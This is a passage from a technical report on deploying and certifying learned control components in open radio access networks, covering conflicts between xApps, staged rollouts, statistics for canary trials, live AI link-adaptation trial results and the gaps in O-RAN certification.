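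The 8 s hold meets the stability condition because it is longer than the 7 s loop delay. However, the hold is timed separately for each setting, so the cap can still change 1 s after a quota does, before either agent has measurements that reflect the new quota.

The researchers ran each arrangement five times, for six minutes with two surges in traffic.

| Arrangement | Swing in the cap after settling | Delay target missed | Throughput target missed |
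|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotas, no agents | 0 blocks | 82.8% | 0.6% |
| Service agent only | 0 blocks | 81.7% | 55.0% |
| Both agents, no arbiter | 8.4 blocks | 84.5% | 40.2% |
| Both agents, with arbiter | 0.4 blocks | 92.9% | 0.3% |

The arbiter reduced the swing by 95% and almost eliminated the second phone's throughput failures. But the service agent caused more of these failures when it ran alone than when it ran with the efficiency agent, so they aren't evidence of a conflict between the two. The swing is better but incomplete evidence. Only the efficiency agent can move the cap, and the researchers never ran it alone, so part of the 8.4-block swing may be that agent's normal response to changing traffic.

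Fixed quotas did almost as well as the arbiter on throughput and better on delay. The high failure rates for delay come largely from the simulated radio, whose delay often exceeded 18 ms whatever the agents did. However, the arbitrated agents reached a lower cap of about 44 blocks instead of 48, which represents an energy saving in this experiment.

The arbiter can also leave the agents stuck. At a typical resting point, the quotas were 26 and 18 blocks and the cap was 44. The service agent couldn't raise a quota, because the total would exceed the cap, and the efficiency agent couldn't lower the cap, because it would fall below the total. The researchers suggest letting an agent propose a higher quota and a higher cap as a single change.

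A simple capacity check accounted for 537 of the arbiter's 548 rejections, because those proposals would have made the quotas exceed the cap. The other 11 broke the 8 s rule. The experiment used only one hold time, so it doesn't show how much the stability condition contributed. The arbiter also hasn't been tested with trained agents, several cells or a real radio link.

### Rechecking the reasons for a decision

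AURA checks a change when an agent proposes it. Belter and Głąbowski address decisions that were sound when the network accepted them but later become unsound. They propose recording each decision's action, the assumptions that justify it, and its dependencies, meaning the resources and other control loops it relies on. A runtime assurance layer would recheck the assumptions whenever something they depend on changes.

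In their example, an energy controller decides to switch off a carrier because traffic is low and no other controller needs it. A capacity controller then predicts a surge. The energy controller's decision was correct when it was made, but its assumptions no longer hold. The assurance layer could accept the action, modify it, delay it, reject it or, if the carrier is already off, roll it back. In this case, the layer reduces the carrier's power instead of switching it off, because the operator ranks continuity of service above saving energy.

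The same record would help in the three-cell example. The saver's decision to switch off A assumes that B and C will stay below 80%. When C reaches 81%, the assurance layer can trace the failed assumption to the balancer's last move. It can then return the moved phones to B, which has room for them, and keep A off. It also has to stop the balancer from repeating the move, or the cycle will restart.

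A trained model comes without a list of its assumptions, so Belter and Głąbowski suggest assembling one from other sources. Operators can supply fixed limits, and the layer can record the state of the network at the time of each decision. Explanation methods may show which inputs mattered, and experience may show where similar decisions failed. If the information is incomplete, the layer can assume that a decision holds only while conditions stay the same. Load and signal strength change constantly, though, so without generous tolerances this rule would invalidate almost every decision.

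An obvious objection is that the checks use up the time available for control. Belter and Głąbowski acknowledge this and express it as a limit:

time for assurance ≤ loop period − time to decide − time to carry out the decision

Comparing every pair of *N* control loops takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 checks. If each check takes 10 microseconds, checking 20 loops takes 1.9 ms, which might fit in a 10 ms period if measurements and commands travel quickly. Checking 100 loops takes 49.5 ms, almost five times the period.

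One proposal is to compare only control loops that share a resource, and to run only the essential checks before an action while deeper analysis continues in the background. This saves time, but the background analysis may find a conflict only after the action has taken effect, and an unrecorded dependency won't trigger a check. The proposal has no experimental results yet, so the overhead of the checks and the share of conflicts they would catch are unknown.

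### Certifying modules one at a time

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of modules. Five modules form 10 pairs, 20 form 190 and 100 form 4,950. Wadud and colleagues' survey cites industry plans for controllers that could host hundreds of xApps.

Each update to a module requires new tests. If each of 20 modules is updated once a month and retested with each of the other 19, a laboratory has to run 380 tests a month, or 2,280 under six traffic conditions. At half an hour each, these take 47.5 days, so a single test network can't finish one month's tests before the next month begins. Comparing stored profiles, as PACIFISTA does, takes much less testing because each module needs profiling only once per version and condition, but it misses conflicts that appear only when the modules react to each other.

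Testing components in pairs can miss conflicts that appear only when three or more act together. Suppose three modules may each reserve up to 40% of a cell's capacity for a different service. Any two can reserve at most 80%, so all three pairs pass, but all three together can try to reserve 120%. A limit on the total would catch this case, but such a limit is harder to write when the shared quantity is interference or the number of handovers.

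A module that keeps adding to its memory after testing may also record the wrong cause for a failure. If the load balancer moves phones to a neighbouring cell just as the energy saver lowers that cell's power, more calls may drop, and the balancer will record the move as a failure. The balancer may then avoid similar moves long after the operator removes the energy saver. A test of the balancer alone can't produce this record, and a test of both modules may end before the record affects a decision.

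Developers can avoid some conflicts by training applications together or merging their policies into one model. But vendors would have to cooperate, and adding an application to a merged model means retraining the model. Developers can also limit how far each application may move a setting. In an example from the survey, a load balancer changes handover offsets only within bounds that are safe for the handover optimiser. Such bounds prevent many direct conflicts, but they wouldn't stop the cycle between the energy saver and the load balancer, which change different settings.

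## How are learned components introduced into live networks, and what have trials shown?

Some faults appear only when a component runs with real subscribers and on the full range of an operator's sites. Operators can limit how many people these faults affect by handing over control in steps. The component first runs in shadow mode, then advises engineers, then controls a few cells before operators extend it across the network. Live-network trials in 2025 and 2026 have produced public results, mostly for link adaptation.

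### Shadow mode and advice

In shadow mode, the component receives live measurements and makes decisions, and software records the decisions without carrying them out. If an rApp switches off cells at night to save energy, for example, engineers can see after two weeks whether it ran on time in the busiest hours, how it handled missing measurements, and whether it ever proposed switching off a full cell. They can move to the next step once they have fixed any faults and can explain the largest disagreements with the existing rules. They still don't know how switching off a cell would affect subscribers, because every cell stayed on.

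A shadow log gives slightly more information about link adaptation, because a block that failed would almost certainly have failed with a denser encoding too. Suppose the model would have chosen a denser encoding than the rule for 300 blocks, and that with the rule's encoding 285 of them got through and 15 failed. The 15 would almost certainly have failed under the model as well. The log doesn't show whether the other 285 would still have got through, and any gain in speed would have to come from those.

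Once the rApp starts giving advice, an engineer approves or rejects each proposal. Approved proposals provide the first real outcomes, and rejected ones point to gaps in the rApp's training. If outcomes are good and rejections become rare, the operator can justify letting the rApp act alone in a few cells. But engineers tend to approve proposals that resemble their own choices, so this step produces little evidence about unusual ones. After several hundred good proposals, they may also approve the next without reading it. The operator can test for this by occasionally inserting a bad proposal that the software will block even if an engineer approves it.

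Nobody can approve a decision in every slot, so a link adaptation model has to skip the advice step. The operator could instead restrict the model's choices, for example to encodings within one level of the one the rule would give.

### Canary cells and wider release

In a canary rollout, the learned component first controls a few cells, and the operator extends it to more only if those cells perform acceptably. Engineers set limits beforehand for measures such as dropped calls, and software restores the old version in any cell that exceeds them.

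The canary cells need comparison cells, because traffic and radio conditions change even without the new component. Suppose average speed in the canaries rises by 15% in the month after the change. If it also rises by 5% in similar cells without the component, perhaps because the schools have closed, the component's effect is an increase of about 9.5% (1.15/1.05 ≈ 1.095). Cells next to a canary make poor comparisons, since the canary may hand phones over to them or interfere with their signals. Engineers should still watch these cells, because harm may appear there first.

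Engineers can switch a component on and off on alternate days in the same cell if little of its effect carries over from one day to the next. This is true of link adaptation, whose conventional offset recovers within milliseconds for a busy phone. The method works less well for a memory module, because the module starts each trial day with more stored cases than it had on the previous one.

A wider release reaches conditions that the canary sites lacked. If a fault affects one site in 500, perhaps because of an old antenna model, ten canary sites have a 2% chance of including an affected site, while a release to 1,500 sites has a 95% chance.

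Scattered canary cells also can't show what happens when neighbouring cells all run the component. A load balancer may work well in one cell because the surrounding cells have spare capacity, but fail when all the cells try to hand off phones at once. Before a regional release, the operator should try the component in at least one block of adjacent cells.

### Rollback and the AT&T outage

Rollback returns cells to the previous version, unlike fallback inside a running loop, which can happen in milliseconds and leaves the component installed. For a learned component, rollback means restoring the old model weights and stored cases as well as the old software. Engineers must also undo the settings the component changed and withdraw any policies it sent over A1.

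An outage at the US operator AT&T, which did not involve AI, shows what can go wrong when an operator changes a live network. The outage began when AT&T made a network change that contained an equipment configuration error, according to the US telecoms regulator, the FCC, in its *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024). More than 125 million devices lost service, and the outage blocked over 92 million voice calls and more than 25,000 calls to emergency call centres, according to TelecomLead's *FCC Releases Report on February 2024 Nationwide AT&T Wireless Service Outage*.

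After an AT&T outage, the FCC criticised the company for not following best practices such as thoroughly testing, reviewing and approving changes beforehand, according to TechRadar's *The FCC reveals what was behind the AT&T outage*. In a later notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024), the FCC judged the outage probably preventable. Changes to a learned component, such as new model weights, a retrained encoder or a new batch of stored cases, can alter the network's behaviour as much as a new configuration file, so each also needs a test and a second person's approval.

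The scale of the outage also shows the limits of testing cell by cell, because a mistake in a system that all cells share can disconnect a whole country. If engineers add a bad batch of cases to a memory store that serves 1,000 cells, every cell can retrieve them at once. To try the new cases in ten cells first, the operator has to give those ten a separate copy of the store.

Reversing a change doesn't necessarily restore full service immediately. AT&T gave priority to FirstNet, the network for emergency services, and Broadband Breakfast's *February AT&T Outage Blocked 92 Million Calls FCC Says* reports that it restored FirstNet by reversing the initial change. Times from the Benton Institute, a communications policy organisation, put this about two hours after the outage began. Full service took at least 12 hours to return. Disconnected phones have to register with the network again, and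 if too many try at once, they can overload the systems that admit them. If 125 million devices register over ten hours, that is an average of about 3,500 a second. An operator rehearsing a rollback should therefore time it until phones have normal service, not just until the old software is running.

People can no longer review every change where software makes most of them. AT&T's network technology chief, Yigal Elbaz, said that AI already makes about 700,000 changes a day in the company's network, or about eight a second, according to IEEE ComSoc Techblog's *Network X Americas*. If one in 100,000 were harmful, the network would receive seven harmful changes a day. People can review the component that makes the changes and the limits on what it may change, but automatic checks have to catch individual mistakes.

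### How many calls a canary needs

Suppose a network normally drops 0.50% of calls and a learned component raises this to 0.55%. The operator wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the component has no effect. The number of calls needed in each group, with and without the component, is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

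The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.0050 and *p*₂ = 0.0055, *n* is about 328,000 calls in each group. A smaller trial that finds no significant difference is weak evidence of safety. For example, with 20,000 calls in each group, the test would miss this rise about nine times in ten.

If each cell handles 200 calls an hour, ten cells produce 328,000 calls in about a week. But the formula assumes that calls are independent, and calls in the same cell share antennas, interference and faults. Suppose true drop rates vary between cells with a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points, so that most cells lie between 0.36% and 0.64%. A longer trial then measures the average drop rate of the ten canary cells more precisely, but it can't show whether those ten happened to be better or worse than the comparison group.

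Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number of calls by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of calls per cell and ρ is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between cells (about 0.0001 in this example).

| Cells in each group | Days needed if calls were independent | Days needed with variation between cells |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.8 | No length of trial is enough |
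| 35 | 2.0 | 31 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Engineers can reduce these numbers by comparing each cell with its own past, which removes the permanent differences between cells. They should also run any trial for at least a full week, even if the numbers in the table allow a shorter one, because weekends differ from weekdays.

A gain in speed is much easier to detect than a rise in dropped calls. If a cell's average speed varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 20%, detecting a 10% gain takes about 63 hours of data from cells in each group, assuming the hours are independent. Detecting a 10% relative rise in dropped calls takes 1,640 hours. A trial long enough to show that a component raises speed can therefore be far too short to rule out a rise in dropped calls.

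Frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If engineers apply a 5% test ten times at equal intervals during a trial, a harmless component will fail at least once about 19% of the time. That may be acceptable when deciding whether to stop, because a false alarm only delays the release, but engineers should wait until they have the planned number of calls before deciding to widen the release.

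### Three million decisions in 50 minutes

A component that decides once a millisecond makes three million decisions in 50 minutes. If none of them fails, the 3/*n* rule puts the failure rate below about one in a million, at 95% confidence. But the rule works only if the decisions are independent and made under conditions like those the component will face later. Consecutive decisions in one cell are not independent, and they don't represent later conditions because the 50 minutes include only one crowd, one spell of weather and probably no equipment faults.

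If failures depend on the crowd or the weather, it is better to measure a trial's length in evenings than in milliseconds. Thirty evenings without a failure are consistent with failures on one evening in ten, and twelve football matches without a failure are consistent with failures at about one match in five. Adding cells broadens the range of sites, phones and traffic, but 1,000 neighbouring cells still have the same weather on a given evening. An operator that wants evidence of performance in snow has to run the trial in winter or somewhere colder.

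### How AI link adaptation works

The conventional rule adjusts an offset after each block, so it can react only to blocks the base station has already sent. This matters little for a phone that receives a block in every slot. But if a phone receives a block only every 20 ms, raising its offset by 3 dB in steps of 0.1 dB takes 600 ms. Until then, the base station sends its data more cautiously than necessary.

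The Swedish equipment maker Ericsson sells a feature that replaces this rule with a prediction. According to GeekRadar's *EE says London's 5G downloads got 26% faster* (2026), the model predicts a suitable download rate from reports about the radio channel and other data from the phone. IEEE ComSoc Techblog's *AT&T and Ericsson boost Cloud RAN performance with AI-native software* reports that the model chooses the modulation and coding for each transmission interval. The model runs in the base station's own processing equipment. Phones need no new software because they receive the same kinds of signal as before.

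For a trial with the Japanese operator SoftBank, Ericsson (2026) trained the model on data from real networks, then tuned it to predict how much the channel could carry and to select a rate. Ericsson (2026) names reinforcement learning as the core technology in its announcement of an Australian trial with Optus. Reinforcement learning could allow the model to optimize for a different goal from that of the conventional rule, which holds the share of failed blocks near a fixed target, often 10%.

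Suppose one encoding carries 4 units of data and fails 10% of the time, while a denser one carries 5 units and fails 25% of the time. On average, they deliver 3.6 and 3.75 units per attempt. A rule that targets a 10% failure rate would choose the first, but a model rewarded for throughput would choose the second. More blocks would need retransmission, so some data would arrive later. Ericsson did not state the model's reward in its announcements with Optus and SoftBank, so an operator should measure tail latency as well as average speed during a trial.

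Neither announcement describes a fallback, what would trigger it, or how often the base station used one during the trials. The conventional offset would be the obvious choice, because the base station can update it in every slot with almost no computation and so keep it ready for use at any moment.

### The live results

In April 2025, Ericsson (2025) announced results from the first field test of its feature, carried out with Bell Canada. Downloads were up to 20% faster, and spectral efficiency, the amount of data carried per unit of spectrum, rose by up to 10%. Telecompetitor's *Ericsson Holds Successful Test of AI-Native Link Adaptation* noted that the press release gave no details of the tests.

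Larger trials followed in 2026. In May, Ericsson (2026) reported results from large-scale trials on T-Mobile's live network in the United States. Fierce Network's *T-Mobile fetes AI RAN innovation with Ericsson* says these trials covered several markets. Ericsson and Orange Spain held a live trial in Madrid in July, according to Telecompaper's *Ericsson and Orange Spain complete Europe's first live AI RAN trial*. By December, Orange was introducing the technology in its Spanish network, and ADSLZone's *Orange empieza a usar IA en su red móvil 5G+* (2026) reported a possible speed increase of more than 20%. The British operator EE went furthest, with a trial in north London in September and a release across its London network in November.

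Nokia, Ericsson's Finnish competitor, has fewer results from live networks. *O2 UK trial Nokia's AI-powered radio access network* (Jackson, 2026) describes a trial at a single O2 site in Paddington, London, which served customers throughout. Nokia's software predicts changes in demand and radio conditions and adjusts the use of radio resources to match.

| Operator and supplier | Place and date | Extent | Reported gain |
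|---|---|---|---|
| Optus, Ericsson | Australia, March 2026 | One site | Cell throughput up by over 20% in medium to poor radio conditions |
| T-Mobile, Ericsson | United States, May 2026 | Several markets | Download speed up by as much as 15%, spectral efficiency by nearly 10% |
| Orange, Ericsson | Madrid, July 2026 | Live standalone 5G network | Speed could rise by more than 20% |
| SoftBank, Ericsson | Japan, August 2026 | Several locations | Both measures up by about 10% on average; best results 50% for speed and 25% for efficiency |
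| O2, Nokia | London, October 2026 | One site | Spectral efficiency up by about 20% |
| EE, Ericsson | London, November 2026 | London network | Download speed up by 26% on average, spectral efficiency by over 13% |

The dates for Optus, T-Mobile, SoftBank, O2 and EE are announcement dates. T-Mobile, SoftBank and EE compared the software with conventional link adaptation. T-Mobile's result is useful for judging a staged release because Ericsson says the gains in the larger trials matched those from earlier tests in fewer places, which makes it less likely that the gains came from a lucky choice of sites.

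The results from AT&T and Verizon are harder to compare. In March 2026, Ericsson (2026) announced a demonstration for AT&T in which the link adaptation model ran on an Intel server processor instead of Ericsson's own hardware. Throughput rose by up to 20%, but Ericsson described the test as a step from a first call towards a working feature, so it is closer to a laboratory result than to a trial with subscribers. In October, *AI in the RAN moves toward the scale test* (Tomás, 2026) reported that AT&T and Verizon had both seen gains in throughput, spectral efficiency and coverage from AI features.

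*Orange takes Nokia AI-RAN into live network testing* (Blackman, 2026) reports that Orange was preparing in September to test Nokia's platform in its live network. Telecompaper's *BT plans live trial of AI-RAN on EE network in 2027* describes another planned trial, in Birmingham, that will run Nokia's software on an Nvidia computer.

### Reading the percentages

SoftBank's largest improvement was about 50%, but its average across all locations was about 10%. The Optus figure covers medium to poor radio conditions, where better predictions have the most room to help, so the average for all of its subscribers would probably be lower. EE's 26% is an average, but results differed between phones, and GeekRadar points out that the announcement doesn't show how much London's slowest connections gained.

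Download speed can also rise by a larger percentage than spectral efficiency. In a simple model of a shared link, the average download speed equals the cell's capacity minus the average traffic it carries. A cell with a capacity of 100 Mbit/s that carries 50 Mbit/s of traffic therefore gives an average download speed of 50 Mbit/s. If better link adaptation raises the capacity by 13%, to 113 Mbit/s, and traffic stays the same, the average speed rises to 63 Mbit/s, a gain of 26%. EE reported almost exactly these two percentage gains, though the match may be a coincidence.

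In the same model, the gain would be only 16% in a quiet cell that carries 20 Mbit/s and 65% in a busy one that carries 80 Mbit/s. The same software can therefore produce very different speed gains in different networks, or in one network at different hours. Spectral efficiency is the better figure for comparing trials, though it also depends on radio conditions and on which sites the operator chose.

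The operators and their suppliers produced all these figures. SoftBank set the requirements for the areas to include, Ericsson trained and tuned the model, and the two companies evaluated it together. This is a normal way to develop a product, but everyone involved had an interest in a good result.

The companies' announcements about the Optus, T-Mobile and SoftBank trials do not give the trial length, number of calls or dropped-call rate, and they report no failures or rollbacks. SoftBank and Ericsson say they evaluated robustness and stability but publish no figures for either. O2 says accessibility and reliability remained stable. If the Paddington site has three cells with 200 calls an hour each, detecting a rise in dropped calls from 0.50% to 0.55% would take about 23 days with the software on and another 23 with it off, even if the calls were independent.

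Commercial use now extends well beyond the trials. Tomás (2026), in *Ericsson says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale*, reported that around 15 Ericsson customers had live deployments or trials in September 2026. IEEE ComSoc Techblog's *Ericsson's Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* cites an estimate by Ericsson's technology chief that about 60,000 network nodes run its AI, with gains of 20% to 25% from the first models. It also cites a report in the trade publication Light Reading that link adaptation produced a gain of about 10% at 60,000 base stations. Its author found no Ericsson document that reconciles the two sets of gains, which may refer to different quantities, such as speed and spectral efficiency.

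A deployment of that size is some evidence of safety, since a fault that regularly disconnected phones at thousands of sites would be hard to hide. It is weaker evidence against smaller harms, because no single subscriber would notice a rise in dropped calls from 0.50% to 0.55%, and only the operators have the data to detect it.

Nokia's forecasts warrant more caution than its trial result. According to the same article, the company says its platform has already shown gains of more than 20% in spectral efficiency and will reach 50% by 2027 and over 100% by 2028. But in a study Nokia commissioned, 50% is a best case that would require conditions such as a heavily loaded cell with a large antenna array and many phones far enough apart for the array to serve them separately.

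### More than one supplier

Blackman (2026) reports in *AI-RAN gets real* that the South Korean operator SK Telecom says scaling these functions across networks with several vendors remains a challenge. In the trials above, each supplier's model worked with that supplier's own base-station software. An operator that uses Ericsson equipment in one region and Nokia equipment in another can't install the same link adaptation model in both. It gets two models with different training data and inputs, and possibly different goals, so a good result from one is little evidence about the other.

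The canary rollout then has to cover each combination of supplier and hardware generation separately. Two suppliers with three generations each make six combinations. If each combination needs 50 canary cells and 50 comparison cells, the operator has to monitor 600 cells, and it may have to repeat this after each major software release. It also needs canary cells along the border between the two suppliers' regions, where phones move from one model to the other.

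Third-party applications should in principle reduce this duplication, but there is far less evidence about them from live networks. In one trial of uplink optimisation, Ericsson and the Japanese operator KDDI integrated a third-party rApp developed in Japan, as Carroll reports in *Ericsson and KDDI Complete AI-Driven Uplink Optimization Trial*.

The KDDI trial shows that an operator and a large vendor can integrate an outside developer's application when they work together. But an rApp acts in loops longer than a second, so the result doesn't extend to third-party control of individual slots. It also doesn't extend to a drop-in memory such as RAN Cortex, which would have to begin at the first step, in shadow mode.

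## What do today's certificates cover, and what do they leave out?

O-RAN's certificates and badges are good evidence that products can exchange messages and carry calls, but weak evidence that a learned component makes good decisions. Ericsson can support its link adaptation feature with results from several operators' live networks. An independent developer with a new xApp has no such record, so a certificate may be the best evidence it can offer.

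### O-RAN's certificate and badges

Only the Open Testing and Integration Centres can grant O-RAN's awards, and only to alliance members, according to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *O-RAN Certification and Badging Program*. There were 11 centres in April 2023, and Chih-Lin I and colleagues count 21 in 2026. Some are professional test houses that check products against adopted specifications, and others are university laboratories that also use their equipment for research.

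| Award | What the centre tests | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Whether one product follows the specification of an interface | That product |
| Interoperability badge | Whether two products work together over a particular interface | Both products |
| End-to-end badge | Whether an assembled system meets minimum requirements for function and security | Every product in the system |

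A certificate for a radio unit shows that its link to the distributed unit follows the specification. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's white paper *O-RAN Testing* (2025) warns that this doesn't guarantee the radio unit will work with any particular distributed unit, because the specification allows so many configurations. A disclaimer in the paper attributes its views to the fifteen companies, universities and research organisations that contributed, not to the alliance. The interoperability badge partly addresses the problem, but only for the pair of units that the centre tested. An operator with a different distributed unit still has to test its own pair.

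For an end-to-end badge, the centre tests the whole system as a black box, connecting phones through it to an application server. The tests include emergency calls and earthquake warnings under heavy load, and the 2026 versions added randomised traffic patterns and a test of heavy signalling across several cells. In November 2025, the Singapore centre awarded an end-to-end badge to the companies G REIGNS and WNC, according to FCP's *O-RAN Global PlugFest Fall 2025* (2026).

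These tests come closest to assessing behaviour, and they cover a learned scheduler built into a vendor's distributed unit. If that scheduler starved emergency calls under the test load, the system should fail the test. But *O-RAN Testing* notes that some products arrive at the laboratory running development software, with certain features disabled, so an operator should check in the test report that the learned feature was switched on.

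The centre must show its reports to any operator that belongs to the alliance and asks for them. Anyone else needs permission from the centre and from every vendor in the test, so an independent xApp developer may be unable to find out how a certified base station performed.

The O-RAN ALLIANCE's awards are meant to save operators and vendors from repeating the same basic checks. The alliance doesn't present them as proof that a product is ready for service, and its *Overview of Open Testing and Integration Centre (OTIC) and O-RAN Certification* (2023) tells operators not to use them in place of their own tests.

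### Awards for applications

In 2023, the awards covered radio, distributed and central units and the links between base stations. By February 2026, the programme's procedures also included a certificate and an interoperability badge for the two controllers' use of the A1 interface. None of these awards is for an xApp, an application that runs on the near-real-time controller. The 2023 overview limits awards to products that implement network functions, and gives the near-real-time controller as an example, but not xApps.

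Tests for rApps are further along. In February 2026, the O-RAN ALLIANCE updated its tests for R1, the interface between an rApp and the non-real-time controller, to include training, deploying and discovering models. After a test is published, an O-RAN ALLIANCE task group reviews whether it is ready for the certification programme before an award can be based on it. A test of model deployment checks only that the rApp and the controller handle the request correctly, so a bad model can pass.

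Tests of an application's decisions are harder to write because O-RAN sets no minimum performance for uses such as energy saving or traffic steering, and two applications for the same use may work on different principles. For these reasons, *O-RAN Testing* concludes that a broadly applicable test with clear pass-fail criteria is impossible.

A test limited to one function can work. The Telecom Infra Project, a separate industry group, awards bronze, silver and gold badges. Deutsche Telekom's *Telekom and partners achieved TIP Silver badge* describes a silver badge for an rApp from AirHop Communications that assigns identifiers to cells. Each 5G cell broadcasts one of 1,008 identifiers, and phones can confuse nearby cells that share one. A tester can count these clashes before and after the rApp runs. Deutsche Telekom supplied the test requirements, so the badge reflects only one operator's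 requirements for that function.

### The coalition's principles

Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the Global Coalition on Telecommunications (GCOT), a group of governments. In January 2025, GCOT published voluntary principles for certifying open radio networks. It wants industry to run the certification, with governments in a supporting role.

The principles call for performance tests as well as conformance, interoperability and security tests. Operators would define the performance requirements for their own uses, as Deutsche Telekom did, so no single pass mark would have to suit everyone. GCOT also suggests separate tiers for private, enterprise and carrier networks, with edge cases and heavy loads tested in the carrier tier. It prefers detailed reports on a product's strengths to a simple pass or fail.

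A second laboratory should be able to repeat any result. Chih-Lin I and colleagues report that centres in Singapore and Japan obtained consistent results when they tested an interface on the same model of radio unit. Repeating a test of a learned model's decisions would be harder, because both laboratories would need the same traffic, phones and radio conditions. GCOT's descriptions of the four kinds of test are written for equipment and interfaces, and don't explain how to test a model's decisions.

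### What 3GPP tests

3GPP's conformance tests measure the quality of the signals a base station transmits and how well it receives weak or distorted ones. They don't cover how the scheduler chooses which phone to serve or how densely to encode the data, because 3GPP leaves those decisions to the vendor. A base station that uses a learned model for link adaptation can therefore pass every test without anyone examining the model's choices.

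3GPP has been working on phone tests for the AI features in Release 19. Laboratory equipment simulates the base station and the radio channel, and the phone has to reach a minimum performance. For beam prediction, for example, a tester can count how often the predicted beam is the best one, or measure how much weaker the predicted beam's signal is than the best beam's.

3GPP's Release 18 study considered unfamiliar conditions under "generalisation". A generalisation test is meant to verify that a feature maintains a minimum level of performance across different scenarios and configurations. However, laboratories need published test conditions to get comparable results, and a phone maker can train its model on those same conditions. A pass is then good evidence of performance in the listed scenarios but much weaker evidence of performance in conditions unlike any of them.

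Two-sided models add another difficulty, because a laboratory can't test a phone's encoder without a decoder. It may therefore fail a good encoder because the decoder suits it badly, or pass a poor one because the decoder is unlike those in real base stations.

### Valid messages, overloaded cell

Suppose an xApp balances load by ordering handovers between neighbouring cells. Cell A has 100 MHz of spectrum and is 90% full. Cell B has 20 MHz and is 40% full. The xApp was trained on cells that all had 100 MHz, so its policy treats 1% of capacity as the same amount in every cell. It moves phones that use 25% of A's capacity to B, which would bring both cells to 65% if B also had 100 MHz.

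If the phones' links are equally good in both cells, they need 25 MHz in B, but B has only 12 MHz free. B would need 33 MHz to serve everyone, 165% of what it has. On average, its phones get about 60% of the capacity they need, including those that were there before the xApp acted.

| Kind of test | What the laboratory sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | Handover orders with the correct fields, in the correct sequence | Pass |
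| Interoperability | A base station that accepts the orders and moves the phones | Pass |
| End-to-end | Calls that continue after handover between two 100 MHz cells, each 65% full | Pass |
| Security | An xApp with valid credentials and permission to order handovers | Pass |

The laboratory would catch the mistake if it gave its two cells different bandwidths, but the interface specification gives it no reason to. Lu and colleagues note more generally that a controller can use E2 or A1 correctly and still be unsafe. They add that it can deliver good average throughput while treating some users unfairly or missing a service's targets.

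### What security controls establish

Security controls can establish that the handover order came from this xApp, that nobody altered it on the way, and that the operator had allowed the xApp to send such orders, but all three were true when the xApp overloaded cell B.

The alliance's February 2026 security update requires the management system to verify that new software is authentic and intact. It also strengthens the rules that limit each user's permissions and make them expire, and adds checks on the software a model depends on. These measures make it harder for an attacker to install a tampered model, but they protect the original model from tampering even if it is flawed.

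Permissions can limit the damage from a bad decision. For example, the operator could allow the xApp to move phones only between cells of equal bandwidth, and the controller would reject any other move. But someone has to recognise the danger before writing that permission.

Security and behaviour overlap in evasion attacks, where an attacker manipulates a model's inputs. The alliance added these attacks to its list of threats in the same update. A phone with a genuine subscription can send false measurements in valid messages, so checking the sender's identity isn't enough. Testers also have to test how the model responds to false data.

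The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) describes a new security certificate for radio units. The certificate doesn't assess the applications that control those units.

### Three levels of certification

In their August 2026 survey, Lu and colleagues found no unified O-RAN test profile for xApps and rApps trained by reinforcement learning. They propose certifying such controllers at three levels, which would also suit other learned components:

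- Conformance means that the controller uses its interfaces correctly.
- Integration means that it works with different suppliers' products within a declared range, and that the operator can install, update, roll back and remove it.
- Assurance of behaviour, which they call intelligence assurance, means that it stays within safety limits, decides on time, copes with missing data and changed traffic, falls back when necessary, and coexists with other applications.

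O-RAN's existing tests cover much of the first two levels. For assurance of behaviour, Lu and colleagues offer a sample test profile that lists what to verify and what evidence to collect, but sets no pass marks. The pass marks in the table below are examples of what a laboratory could use.

| Line of the profile | Possible pass mark | Could all operators share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Interface conformance | The product passes every mandatory message test | Yes |
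| Installation and updates | Twenty rollbacks in a row restore the old version and its settings | Yes |
| Delay | No late decision in 300,000 loops at the declared load | Yes, if the developer declares the limit |
| Safety limits | No forbidden action takes effect in 3,000 varied scenarios | The method, but not the limits |
| Robustness | In every scenario, dropped calls stay within 0.1 percentage points of the existing rules' rate | The method, but not the scenarios |
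| Explanation and audit | The log holds the inputs, model version and action for every decision | Yes for the log, but not for the quality of explanations |
| Conflicts | Settings stop swinging within ten minutes of a change in traffic | Only if they run the same applications |
| Privacy and provenance | The developer lists all software components and sources of training data | Yes for completeness, but not for whether the data suit the network |

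The white paper is right that no single pass mark would suit every load balancer. But laboratories could agree on how to run the scenarios and measure the results, and let each operator set its own limits.

Comparing the xApp with existing rules isn't enough by itself. If the old load-balancing rule also ignored bandwidth, it would overload cell B too, and the xApp would pass because it did no worse. An absolute limit, such as never filling a cell above 85% of its own capacity, would catch both, but only if the test scenarios include cells of unequal size. Passing 3,000 scenarios drawn at random from realistic conditions would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000 under those conditions only.

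### A descriptor for a learned controller

A laboratory can't choose suitable scenarios until the developer states what the controller is for. Lu and colleagues found no O-RAN document in which the developer of such a controller makes all the necessary statements together. They propose a controller-assurance descriptor, which would standardise the claims a laboratory has to test but not the algorithm. For the load-balancing xApp, it might contain these entries:

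| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Each cell's downlink load as a share of its downlink capacity, every 500 ms |
| Actions | Handover orders for up to 20 phones per cell in each loop |
| Objective | Equal percentage load on neighbouring cells |
| Safety limit | No cell above 85% load as a result of a handover order |
| Delay | Order sent within 100 ms of the measurement |
| Fallback | The base station's own load-balancing rule, after one missed decision |
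| Training data | One year of records from 400 city cells with 100 MHz each |
| Scope | City cells with 100 MHz |
| Possible conflicts | Applications that change handover offsets or antenna tilt, or switch cells off |

The proposal also includes the model's origin and the measures an operator should monitor. With this descriptor, an operator could see before installation that cell B is outside the xApp's scope. The management system could also check the bandwidths and block the xApp's activation there.

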